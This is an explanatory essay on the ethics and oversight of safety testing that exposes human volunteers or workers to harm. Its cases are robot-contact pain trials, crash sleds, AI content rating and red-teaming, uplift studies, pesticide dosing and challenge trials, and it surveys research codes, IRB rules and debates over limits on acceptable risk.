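# Research ethics when safety evaluation exposes people to harm

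## When does a safety test count as research on people, and who must review it?

Research ethics is the set of principles, laws and committee procedures that govern studies on people. Most of it developed around medicine, where a patient may benefit from the treatment under study. In safety evaluation, sometimes the only way to get an answer is to expose a person to the harm, or to a mild form of it. For example, an engineer may need to know how hard a machine can be allowed to hit someone, or a company may need to know what its chatbot will produce when provoked. The person exposed gets no treatment in return, and most of the benefit goes to strangers.

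Collaborative robots share a workspace with people without a fence, so an arm will occasionally hit someone. To set limits on force and pressure, researchers press or strike a volunteer with an instrumented device, raising the load in small steps until the volunteer reports the first slight pain, called pain onset, which ends the trial. The volunteer risks soreness and bruising, or a more serious injury if the apparatus fails.

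Crash researchers seat healthy adults in a car or on a sled and put them through a low-speed collision, or its equivalent, while sensors record how the head, neck and trunk move. Dummies and donated bodies can take far more violent impacts, but they cannot brace or report a headache the next morning, and muscle tension changes how a body moves at low speeds. The researchers choose speeds they expect to cause no injury, or none that lasts.

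AI developers pay people to read and grade what a model produces, including threats and sexual abuse, so that the model or an automatic filter can learn to avoid such output. Other workers do red-teaming, which means trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. They may spend a working day inventing abusive requests. The harm is psychological and may build up over weeks. Many of these people are employees or contractors.

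A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task, compared with people who lack it. Researchers usually worry that a novice with AI help might do something dangerous, so they use a harmless proxy task that needs the same skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Within two attempts, four of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with three of the five who had only the internet. With ten participants, that difference means little. The laboratory's Human Subjects Review Board approved the study before anyone enrolled, and the participants gave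 written consent.

Whether the other kinds of test get a similar review depends less on how much they harm people than on who funds them, who employs the people involved, and why the tester wants the results. This is partly for historical reasons.

### The research codes

*The Nuremberg Code* dates from 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg tried German doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first of its ten points makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must know the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment and the hazards that one could reasonably expect, and whoever runs the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of that consent. Several of the other points apply to crash sled tests as much as to hospital experiments. The results must be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study", so researchers must first look for an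 alternative. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. No experiment may go ahead where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except "perhaps" where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage. The subject may stop only on reaching a state in which going on seems impossible, whereas the modern right is to leave at any time without penalty. The Code doesn't provide for a committee, so the scientist who wants the result also judges the risk.

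The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and added review by an independent committee in 1975. Under the current version, from October 2024, researchers must get a research ethics committee to approve their protocol before the study begins. The committee must be independent of the researcher and the sponsor, and it has the right to monitor and suspend the study. The importance of the objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, and people harmed by the research must receive appropriate treatment and compensation. The 2024 revision replaced the word "subjects" with "participants" and calls on everyone involved in medical research to uphold its principles, whereas earlier versions addressed mainly physicians. The declaration is still about medical research, so it probably covers a study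 of how much pressure a finger can bear but probably not a day of grading a chatbot's insults. It has no legal force of its own.

A national commission that Congress created in 1974 wrote *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) inherited. The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information, and that those less able to decide for themselves are protected. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. Under this principle, the commission warned against choosing subjects for "their easy availability" or their compromised position. That warning applies to employees, whom an employer can easily recruit by email.

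The commission also recognized that a volunteer, who takes on a risk without needing to, may want to know considerably more about it than a patient who needs care. The Belmont Report therefore tentatively suggests a standard of "the reasonable volunteer" for deciding how much to disclose. Nearly everyone in a safety test is such a volunteer. The report is less helpful on what needs review. It separates research from medical practice and holds that any element of research in an activity should trigger review. But the commissioners had doctors in mind, and this distinction does not show where research ends and product testing or paid work begins.

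The Common Rule turned these principles into binding regulation. HHS first published it in 1991, and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted it. The agencies issued the current version in 2017, with a compliance date in January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The rule requires informed consent, fair selection of subjects and review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies of the products it regulates. In September 2022 it proposed aligning them with the Common Rule, but it has not finalized the change. The FDA's rules apply even to drug companies that use only their own money, so privately funded drug trials also go through an IRB. The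 FDA does not ordinarily regulate factory robots, family cars or general-purpose chatbots.

### What the definitions cover

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation", designed "to develop or ...". A safety test can therefore be research, depending on its purpose. A robot maker that strikes twenty volunteers to choose the speed setting of one product learns about that product, while a laboratory that does the same to find a pain limit for all robots is seeking general knowledge, even though the volunteers' injuries are the same. The line is blurry in the regulation itself, which exempts taste tests and "consumer acceptance studies" of food. Those exemptions would be pointless if product testing could never count as research.

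The definition excludes some activities whatever their design, including journalism, public health surveillance and authorized operations in support of national security missions. A government agency that had its staff probe an AI model as part of a security operation could perhaps rely on the last exclusion.

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information or biological samples "through intervention or interaction", or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. Intervention includes manipulating the person's environment for research purposes, so showing someone abusive text can qualify, as can striking their forearm. The word "about" makes the definition harder to apply to some tests. Crash-test data are plainly about the volunteer's neck, but a rater's score for a chatbot's reply is, on its face, about the reply.

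Minimal risk means that the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" are no greater than "those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not specify whose daily life. A rugby player faces a higher risk of injury in an ordinary week than an office clerk does. A professional content moderator sees material every day that most people never see, and it would be perverse to call further exposure minimal risk for that reason.

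Whether a study counts as minimal risk affects how it is reviewed and what volunteers must be told. For kinds of study on an official list, one experienced reviewer can approve minimal-risk work without a meeting. A board may also waive consent for minimal-risk research if the waiver does not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare and the study would be impracticable without it. Above minimal risk, the researchers must tell volunteers whether any compensation or medical treatment is available after an injury. The Code of Federal Regulations does not require researchers to provide either, which makes it weaker than the Declaration of Helsinki on this point. The Code does forbid consent forms in which the volunteer appears to give up legal rights or to release the researchers from liability for negligence.

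The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" helps distinguish the four kinds of test. It frees these interventions on consenting adults from most of the rule, subject to conditions on privacy. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, it must be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. A robot study that continues until people feel pain does not qualify. Deliberate collisions don't qualify either unless the investigator can call them harmless in advance, which is often what the study is testing. Grading abusive material fails the condition on offense. An uplift study in which people answer written questions, with or without a chatbot, might qualify if it is short. One in which they handle bacteria at a bench fits badly, because the exemption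 covers only information from verbal or written responses and audiovisual recording.

### How a board decides

An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest may only supply information to the review. Except in expedited review, a majority of the members, including a nonscientist, must meet, and a majority of those present must vote to approve the study. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. It can also send someone to observe the consent process or the experiment, and it can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm. The board normally reviews studies that need full board review again at least once a year. Officials of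 the institution may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused.

To approve a study, the board must find that:

- the design is sound, exposes nobody to unnecessary risk and, where appropriate, relies on procedures that the subjects would undergo anyway for diagnosis or treatment;
- the risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge that may result;
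- the selection of subjects is equitable;
- the researchers will seek informed consent and document it, unless a waiver applies;
- the plan provides, where appropriate, for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe;
- the plan protects privacy and confidentiality, again where appropriate;
- additional safeguards protect people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as prisoners, children and the economically disadvantaged.

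Volunteers seldom benefit directly from a safety test, so the board's review depends almost entirely on weighing the risk to them against the knowledge gained. In doing so, the board must not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, a restriction that matters mostly to people outside the study.

These criteria are loose, and boards use practical questions to apply them. The Harvard University Area IRB's *Member Handbook* tells reviewers to begin with the consent form and ask whether a junior-high student could explain the study after reading it. Reviewers then check that the sample is large enough to answer the research question but small enough to limit the number of people at risk, that the protocol has criteria for stopping, both for one subject and for the whole project, and that the payment is not so attractive that it distorts people's judgment of the risk.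 These checks are easy to apply to a robot rig, but a board of psychologists and physicians may have nobody with the technical expertise to tell whether the brake on a crash sled is reliable. The Code of Federal Regulations lets such a board call in outside experts, who may advise but not vote.

### Who falls outside

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) stress in *Science Is the Thing* that IRB review of other research is the institution's choice. Many universities choose to require it. The Harvard University Area IRB, for example, has jurisdiction over all research on people by the university's investigators, with or without funding. But Morris and colleagues also cite a 2006 count of at least 174 institutions that had declined to apply the federal regulations to work without federal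 money. These institutions could still review such work, but they were free to decide what the review involved.

A private company usually has no IRB, and in most of the United States it doesn't need to ask one before running a study it pays for itself, such as a carmaker's sled runs or an AI developer's uplift study. The Common Rule leaves stricter state rules in place, so states can require more. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to research on people whatever its funding. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that formal review may not be compulsory for uplift studies without federal funds, but they recommend it as a step toward making such research legitimate.

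Other safety tests don't count as research because of their purpose. A technician who puts a hand in the path of every hundredth robot arm, to check that the arm stops, is doing quality control, and the result concerns that batch. A driver who tests a prototype's brakes on the company's track and a moderator who reads what a chatbot wrote overnight are doing their jobs. Workplace safety law, contract law and negligence law still apply to all of them, but none of these laws requires an independent committee to review beforehand whether the knowledge is worth the exposure.

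Suppose a university with a federal grant pays fifty volunteers to grade 5,000 chatbot replies for cruelty, including threats and sexual insults, for a study of how people judge verbal abuse. The Common Rule applies because the work is systematic, it aims at general knowledge, and the researchers obtain information about the volunteers (their judgments) by showing them the text. The exemption for benign interventions does not apply because the material is offensive. The consent form must name distress as a foreseeable risk, and volunteers may leave at any time without penalty.

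If a contractor's staff grade the same replies to train a filter for one company's product, without federal support, the federal rule does not apply. Even with a federal contract it might not apply, because the purpose is to build a working filter and the data are about the replies, although whether crowdworkers in this position are human subjects is disputed. So no board reviews the plan, no research consent form is required, and someone who stops after forty replies may lose the shift or the job. The staff's work gets less review than the volunteers' did, even though the staff may grade such material every week for a year and the volunteers did it for an afternoon.

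### Review that no law requires

A company without its own review board can hire a commercial IRB, which is independent of the institutions that conduct or sponsor research and reviews studies for a fee. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that commercial IRBs reviewed 25 percent of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Over the same period, their number fell through mergers, partly because of private equity investment. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a brief from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that wants stricter supervision, says that two companies, Advarra and WCG, handle nearly all the US drug trials that go to for-profit boards. The brief objects that these boards have a financial incentive to approve their clients' proposals, and to do so quickly,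 but it offers no evidence that they approve worse studies. University boards also have reasons to please applicants, who are their colleagues and whose grants go to their employer.

Large technology companies also review their own work. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both have in-house committees for studies on people, and papers by their researchers cite those committees' approval. When the work has no federal support, the Common Rule does not dictate who sits on such a committee. The company decides whether to include an outside member or a nonscientist, and whether to bar members with conflicts of interest from voting. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), writing from within Google DeepMind, gives reasons for caution about corporate research in general. A task may serve a company's goals without serving the participants' interests. The company also has far more money and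 legal knowledge than participants, some of whom must sign confidentiality agreements before they begin. Even when such an agreement permits them to report harm, its wording may deter them.

Academic conferences apply pressure later, when researchers submit a paper. McKee used a language model to read the proceedings of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS for 2021 and 2022 and AAAI for 2021 to 2023, and found that roughly 9 percent of papers had collected original data from people. Of those papers, 53.6 percent at NeurIPS reported an independent ethics review and 43.8 percent reported informed consent, compared with 9.9 and 2.6 percent at AAAI. These figures cover only what was reported, and some researchers surely obtained consent without mentioning it. NeurIPS has had a submission checklist with a question on IRB approval since 2021, which may explain part of the gap. If so, checklists change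 what people report and perhaps what they do. But researchers complete the checklist after they have finished collecting data, and they never complete one for a test that nobody plans to publish. The wording of a checklist also matters. The one used by the Association for Computational Linguistics, for example, treats annotators as a category distinct from human subjects.

Funders can act earlier, by requiring ethics review before they release money. Investigators provisionally awarded a grant by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, usually need IRB approval before they can accept the money. A foundation that pays for uplift studies or robot research could set the same condition. But when a developer pays for its own product's safety test, it would be imposing the condition on itself.

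### Is review already too heavy?

Many researchers would object to extending this system because they think it already does too much. Morris and colleagues argue that American review has reached "Hyper-Protectionism", in which the costs to science far outweigh the gains in protection. Much of their evidence is personal. In 2006 Evan Morris asked the board at Indiana University for permission to be a subject in a brain-imaging study of intravenous alcohol that Morris had helped design, with a class of students watching. The board asked how the investigator would "consent himself" and gave approval after the semester had ended. At Yale in 2020, a request to use a new scanner in place of an old one drew advice about a type of scanner irrelevant to the study. At Rutgers, the board regularly tells social scientists without federal funding to stop when they recruit more people than planned. The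 paper also cites Werner Forssmann, who in 1929 pushed a catheter through a vein into his own heart and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Morris and colleagues think a modern board would have objected to his experiment.

The complaint about self-experiment applies to safety testing because engineers may test a robot on their own forearms. Forssmann understood the risk as well as anyone, so a consent form would probably have added little. He had also defied his boss by going ahead. A junior engineer whose manager is standing beside the robot may instead feel pressure to take part, and an outside reviewer can help guard against that.

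The cases show that IRB review causes delay and some silliness, but they can't show that it does more harm than good, because nobody has measured the good it does. GAO found that neither the FDA nor the HHS office responsible for research protections had assessed how well IRB review protects people. Both agencies also inspect few of the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States. The HHS office aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. HHS has since convened experts on how to measure the effectiveness of review but has not adopted a new measure. Arnold Ventures concludes from the same record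 that review is too weak, since a board can pass an inspection of its paperwork while approving studies that put people at unreasonable risk.

Both complaints may be right about different places. The delays that Morris and colleagues describe happened at universities with standing review boards, and several involved low-risk studies. Companies and their contractors do most of the work of provoking and grading harmful AI output, and the usual problem there is that no board reviews it. The slow handling of a scanner amendment at Yale is a good reason to reform how boards handle amendments, but it has little bearing on whether someone independent should read the plan before a contractor's staff start a year of working with threats and sexual insults.

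## How much risk may a volunteer accept for other people's safety?

An independent committee that reads the plan still has to decide how much risk is too much. Ethicists use the term "net risk" for the risk that remains after subtracting any benefit to the participant. A safety test offers volunteers no medical benefit, so all of its risk is normally net risk.

The Common Rule requires the risk to be reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge, but sets no upper limit. Segal and Wendler (2024) note in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that most regulations set no such limit for consenting adults, yet most review committees regard some risks as too high even if the volunteer is willing to take them. Philosophers disagree about whether committees are entitled to impose a limit and, if so, what justifies it.

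### No ceiling if the consent is valid

The case against a ceiling on risk starts from the idea that public policy should promote the general good and respect people's choices about their own lives. Both aims support a study when an informed adult agrees to the risk and the expected benefit to others outweighs it. The blog post *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021) therefore holds that the risk only has to be proportionate to the social value of the information.

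The ethicist David Shaw argues that because society lets people take up very dangerous sports and hobbies with little social value, it would be absurd to forbid them to take the same risk for science. As Różyńska describes his view in a Polish article, a committee should make sure that consent is informed and voluntary, and leave the decision about risk to the volunteer. Shaw's view goes further than the blog post because it also drops the proportionality test.

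Segal and Wendler reply with an imaginary study in which ten competent adults each accept a 50 percent chance of death. The study has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit exceeds the five expected deaths. Segal and Wendler still think the study would be wrong, mainly because of what it does to the ten participants. They also doubt the comparison with sport, because a skydiver may find a meaning in skydiving that nothing safer could provide, while someone who wants to help others has many safer ways to do it.

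Defenders of the no-ceiling view can answer that the expected benefit of real studies is hardly ever large enough to justify a large risk of death, since nobody knows in advance whether the results will be useful. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Williams and colleagues that reflects this caution by requiring more benefit relative to harm as the risk rises. In a low-risk study, the expected benefit to the population must at least equal the expected harm to participants. A medium-risk study needs 100 times as much benefit as harm, and a high-risk study needs 1,000 times as much if the risk is below 1 percent. Above 1 percent, the multiple is 1,000x², where x is the risk divided by 1 percent. At a 10 percent risk of death, the multiple is 100,000, so a study that exposed ten people to that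 risk, with one expected death, would have to save an expected 100,000 lives.

Williams and colleagues offer these numbers to start a discussion, and the square is fairly arbitrary. But under a rule like this, someone can reject any absolute limit on risk and still turn down nearly every dangerous study.

### A ceiling taken from other activities

The philosopher Alex London argues that if society allows people to take a certain risk for others in one activity, and research resembles that activity in the relevant ways, then research may impose the same net risk but no more. According to Miller and Joffe's *Limits to research risks* (2009), London requires that the activity aim to help others, that one party act as the agent of another, and that there be some public oversight. His examples include firefighting and emergency paramedical services.

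Miller and Joffe doubt that the second condition fits research. A lawyer must pursue the client's interests, but a researcher follows a protocol for the benefit of strangers. They suggest living organ donation to an unrelated recipient as a closer match. A professional operates on a healthy person for someone else's benefit, and the donor's risk of death is roughly 0.03 to 0.5 percent. Donation is also closer to a robot-contact test than firefighting is, because a firefighter can use skill to reduce the danger and a volunteer under a test rig mostly can't.

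Miller and Joffe then test their own comparison between research and organ donation. Suppose researchers asked healthy people to give up a kidney or part of a lung for a laboratory study of organ preservation, then discarded the organs. The surgical risk would be the same as in donation, but most committees would hesitate. Miller and Joffe attribute this to the difference in benefit, since a transplant will very probably save or improve a life, while any single study may produce nothing useful. A risk that is acceptable in donation may therefore be too high in research. *Towards identifying an upper limit of risk* defends the use of comparisons but concedes that the activities usually compared with research have surer benefits and bring risk-takers considerably more social esteem.

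Circularity is also a problem, because the comparison helps only if the risk in the other activity is itself justified, and some jobs are dangerous because employers neglect safety. London's defenders can restrict the comparison to activities that people have good reason to approve of, but then those reasons justify the risk and the comparison adds little. Miller and Joffe conclude that comparisons are at best suggestive. They reject any limit fixed in advance, advise caution because the benefits are uncertain and deaths damage public trust, and would accept higher risks in a public health emergency.

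Uncertainty about the benefit is probably a weaker objection to some safety tests than to laboratory medicine. If a robot standard has no pressure limit for the back of the hand, a study that measures one has an obvious use. An exploratory crash study that is not meant to inform a particular design decision is harder to defend.

### Comparing one harm at a time

A committee needs a way to compare a study's risks with those of whatever activity it chooses as a benchmark. *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, 2010) cites a survey of American IRB chairpersons about allergy skin tests: 23 percent thought the risk minimal, 43 percent a minor increase over minimal, and 27 percent more than a minor increase. The chairpersons were relying on intuition, and people tend to overrate unfamiliar risks.

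In the four-step method of Rid and colleagues, the committee lists a procedure's possible harms, rates each one on a seven-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, estimates its likelihood, and compares that with the likelihood of equally serious harms in a chosen everyday activity. Their example activities are car travel and sport. The skin test passes because none of its harms is more likely than equally serious harms in those activities. Liver biopsy fails because it perforates the gallbladder in 12 to 22 of every 100,000 people, while a comparable injury, a complete tear of a knee ligament, happens to about 8 in 100,000 at a sports practice. Up to 40 in 100,000 people die from the biopsy, compared with about 0.2 in 100,000 on a riskier car trip.

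The scale suits safety tests fairly well because it covers mental as well as physical harm. A bruise is negligible, a headache is small, and major depression that recurs over decades is severe. A simple fracture and a month of moderate insomnia are both moderate, so a committee could compare a volunteer's broken finger in a robot test with a content moderator's lost sleep.

The third step is the difficult one. If 100 volunteers go through a robot-contact test and nobody breaks a bone, the true fracture rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. That is about forty times the rate of 70 in 100,000 that Rid and colleagues give for fractures and dislocations in a surfing contest. Committees must therefore rely on engineering evidence, such as the largest force the rig can produce. Rid and colleagues also leave open which activities are fair comparators,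 so crash researchers who liken their tests to bumper-car rides still have to explain why the risk of those rides is an acceptable standard for research.

### A number

David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed that healthy volunteers should not face more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Resnik argues that some paternalism is justified because volunteers seldom fully understand the risks, and that a disaster also hurts institutions and science. A clear limit lets investigators know how much risk is acceptable. The limit is a guideline, and a study of a compelling problem may slightly exceed it.

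Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find it unclear how the 1 percent figure was derived. They observe that it roughly matches an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 95. But the risk from one ordinary car ride is at most about 1 in 300,000, some 3,000 times lower. The lifetime figure might be the better comparison because a study is usually a single event, but the single-ride figure might be better because a study ends within days or weeks.

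| Activity | Deaths per 100,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One riskier car trip | 0.2 | Rid and colleagues |
| A year of road traffic in the UK | 2.5 | Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues |
| Firefighting, per fire incident | 3.4 | Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues |
| A year of military service | 37.6 | Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues |
| Donating a kidney | 30–60 | Segal and Wendler |
| Donating a kidney or part of a lung or liver | 30–500 | Miller and Joffe |
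| A lifetime of US road traffic | about 1,050 | Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues |

A 1 percent risk of death or permanent injury is far too high a limit to guide most safety tests. At that limit, a robot laboratory testing 200 volunteers would expect to kill or permanently injure two of them. Resnik could fairly reply that the figure is only an upper limit, and that a committee must still reject a much smaller risk if the study's value doesn't justify it.

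### Limits within consent itself

Segal and Wendler think that comparisons and numbers don't explain the limit on risk, and that public trust is a poor explanation. If a lethal study were wrong only because the public might react, it would be acceptable to run it in secret or while a war distracted the public.

They look instead at what consent does. Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, such as entering their home. People have this power either because it serves their interests or because respect for them requires it. On both accounts, the power has limits. Nobody can make their own enslavement permissible by agreeing to it, for example. Because people make mistakes, they are better off without the power to authorize someone else to play Russian roulette with their head, which would hardly ever help them and would sometimes be fatal.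 Acting on such an offer would also treat the person's life as unworthy of protection.

A careful volunteer with settled values may object to being denied an option because other people are careless. Segal and Wendler accept that there may be a few such volunteers, but a rule that accommodated them would leave many others unprotected.

Their theory is less helpful on where the limit lies. They criticize comparisons for explaining nothing, yet they rely on a comparison with organ donation to set the limit. They would allow kidney biopsies for research because they consider the risk comparable to that of donating a kidney. By their figures, however, a biopsy carries a 0.0125 to 0.3 percent risk of death, and the top of that range is five times the highest figure for donation. They note that the biopsy data come from people with kidney disease, so healthy volunteers may fare better.

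A well-run robot-contact or low-speed crash test should fall well below all of these ceilings. Here the committee's time is better spent checking whether the risk estimate is sound and whether the question can be answered without a living volunteer. Regulators have had to settle similar questions about studies that expose volunteers to pesticides or deliberately infect them.

### Volunteers who swallowed pesticides

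The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pesticide residues in food. It normally takes the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divides it by 10, in case people are more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. A 1996 law added a further factor of up to 10 to protect children. Several manufacturers responded by giving pesticides to volunteers, hoping to show that the first factor was unnecessary. Suppose animals tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. With all three factors set at 10, the limit is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. If the EPA drops the first factor because people prove no more sensitive than the animals, the limit rises to 0.1.

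Critics objected that the companies were putting people at risk to weaken a protection. The companies answered that human data made the limits more accurate. In 1998 the EPA said it would not use the studies until it had resolved the dispute. It eventually turned to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

The National Research Council's *Intentional Human Dosing Studies for EPA Regulatory Purposes* (2004) accepts that more accurate exposure limits benefit society, even when they are looser. But the Council allows less risk when a study does less for health. A study meant only to raise the permitted exposure must pose no identifiable risk, or there must be a "reasonable certainty" that participants will suffer no impairment or pain, even briefly. A study that also protects health or the environment may carry more risk. For example, *The ethics of human volunteer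 studies involving experimental exposure to pesticides* notes that a dosing study may confirm a biomarker, a measurable sign of exposure that doctors can later use to monitor workers. The Council rules out any study that researchers could expect to cause lasting harm, whatever its benefits.

Every study must also address an important regulatory question that animal tests and ordinary observation can't settle, and have enough participants to answer it. A study too small to detect an effect exposes people without answering the question, and could make a harmful pesticide look safe.

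These conditions would cause difficulties for robot makers. A pain-onset study deliberately causes people slight pain. If its sole purpose were to let robots move faster and hit harder, it would fail the Council's test for studies that only loosen a limit. It could pass if the results also prevented injuries, for example by replacing a guessed limit that is too high for some parts of the body. The Council wrote only for the EPA, but a committee could sensibly ask any sponsor whether a study will make other people safer or merely let a product expose them to more risk.

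The Council recommended that a high-level board review dosing studies both before they begin and before the EPA uses the results. In 2005 Congress barred the EPA from relying on pesticide dosing studies until it had a rule in place. The 2006 rule extends protections modeled on the Common Rule to privately funded studies that deliberately expose people to pesticides and are intended for submission to the EPA. It forbids new studies of this kind on children or pregnant women, but sets no numerical limit on the risk other volunteers may accept. Researchers must send the agency their plans in advance, and a Human Studies Review Board of outside experts advises on proposals and finished studies.

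The EPA's rule covers research that companies fund themselves, which the Common Rule generally does not. The EPA could regulate this research because manufacturers needed the agency to accept their data. Bodies that write robot or vehicle standards have similar leverage if they are willing to refuse data from studies that had no independent review.

### Volunteers who agree to be infected

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy people to study a disease or test a vaccine. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 such trials between 1980 and 2021, with more than 15,000 participants. Researchers reported 24 serious adverse events, affecting fewer than 0.2 percent of participants, and no deaths or permanent damage. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* adds that many designs carry a fairly high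 chance of severe but short-lived symptoms, and that complications after the infection may be underreported.

The safety record is good partly because researchers chose diseases they could treat and watched volunteers closely, so it can't show that a trial with a new or incurable disease would be as safe. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists two limits that commentators have proposed specifically for infection trials: minimal risk, or a higher threshold that excludes irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal infections. Binik (2020) rejects both and would apply the same limits as in any other study that offers participants no corresponding benefit. That seems right, because a one in a million chance of death is no worse when it comes from an infection than from any other study procedure.

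The World Health Organization (WHO) has taken more than one line. According to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, its 2021 guidance says that studies posing "serious or irreversible harm" should not go ahead, whatever the benefits. The same guidance accepts that participants in Covid-19 trials might face more risk or uncertainty than in some other acceptable studies on healthy people. A later WHO draft on emergencies sets no threshold and asks reviewers to look at:

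- the scientific justification;
- the balance of benefits and risks;
- consultation and public engagement;
- coordination among those involved;
- the choice of site;
- the choice of participants;
- review by experts;
- informed consent.

Whether a study falls within a risk limit depends on how its risk is estimated, and estimates for Covid-19 varied widely. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* reports that by the end of March 2020, data from China put the death rate among infected young people at 0.03 percent, or about 1 in 3,300. By the time a team at Imperial College London submitted its protocol, the estimate for a young, healthy volunteer was 1 in 250,000. Yet in 2021 the charity 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials, was using a figure of about 1 in 10,000. Part of the gap exists because the death rate in the general population overstates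 the danger to volunteers whom doctors have screened and will treat at once. As the known risk of death fell, doctors were also learning about long Covid, which raised the known risk of lasting illness, and a limit on deaths alone would not have accounted for that increase.

Committees also have to choose between limiting the risk to each person and limiting the total harm. Eyal, in *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, compares a small challenge trial with a large field trial, in which researchers wait to see which vaccinated people fall ill in everyday life. Suppose 50 challenge volunteers each run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and 30,000 field volunteers each run an added risk of 1 in 100,000. The challenge trial is ten times as dangerous for each person, but it has 0.005 expected deaths, compared with 0.3 in the field trial. Eyal also warns that committees answer for harm to participants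 but not for harm to patients who wait longer for a treatment. In a robot safety test, the equivalent harm is to workers injured by an overly strong robot while the study awaits approval.

Asking the public how much risk to allow would not necessarily loosen the rules. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe a survey in which Grimwade and colleagues asked British citizens and experts in the field about hypothetical infection trials. At every level of risk, the experts were more willing than the public to let people take part.

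### Payment

The National Research Council does not count payment as a benefit that can offset the risks of a dosing study, because a sponsor could then justify any risk by paying more. It does require fair payment, but ethicists disagree about what is fair. Some would pay volunteers only for their time and trouble. In *A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments*, Różyńska (2022) notes the lack of consensus and offers arguments for pay that also rises with risk, as it often does in dangerous jobs.

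The standard worry about generous pay is undue inducement, meaning that the money distorts a person's judgment of the risk. A large sum can also change someone's decision without distorting their judgment, because they may understand the danger and reasonably decide that the money is worth it. If the committee has already found the risk acceptable, it is hard to see why accepting it for $2,000 is worse than accepting it for $50. Low pay is also a problem, because a company may profit from results that volunteers suffered for.

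Payment can still cause harm even when a committee has approved the average risk. Someone who needs the fee has a reason to hide an old neck injury that raises their risk above the estimate and may spoil the data. Some people also join one study after another. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* finds that drug trials on healthy people are relatively safe overall, but researchers know little about cumulative risk to serial participants because committees review one study at a time. Independent medical screening and a register of participants would address these problems more directly than a cap on fees.

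*Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* makes a different objection to some paid studies. It argues that volunteers in a study with no social value can only be there for the money, so inviting them treats them as mere means, whereas people can join a socially valuable study mainly for its value and accept payment as well. This assumes a lot about motives, since a volunteer in a valuable study may care only about the money. But it gives committees another reason to reject a test whose results nobody will use, however well it pays.

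### When the researcher is the volunteer

According to Miller and Joffe, the Nuremberg Code's tentative exception for physicians who take part in their own dangerous experiments was a reference to the US Army doctor Walter Reed. Around 1900, Reed's team in Cuba exposed people to mosquitoes and infected blood to learn how yellow fever spreads. The disease killed an estimated 10 to 60 percent of its victims, and doctors could offer only supportive care. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, including members of the team, and one investigator who had experimented on himself died.

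Morris and colleagues defend self-experiments because the researcher consents to the risk. In 1983, Henry Wagner's group at Johns Hopkins University scanned dopamine receptors in the brain of a living baboon and then in Wagner's own brain, after a colleague had injected him with the same radioactive tracer. The published paper mentions no consent form or review board. Morris and colleagues argue that neither was needed because Wagner, like Forssmann when he catheterized himself, already understood the risk and chose to take it.

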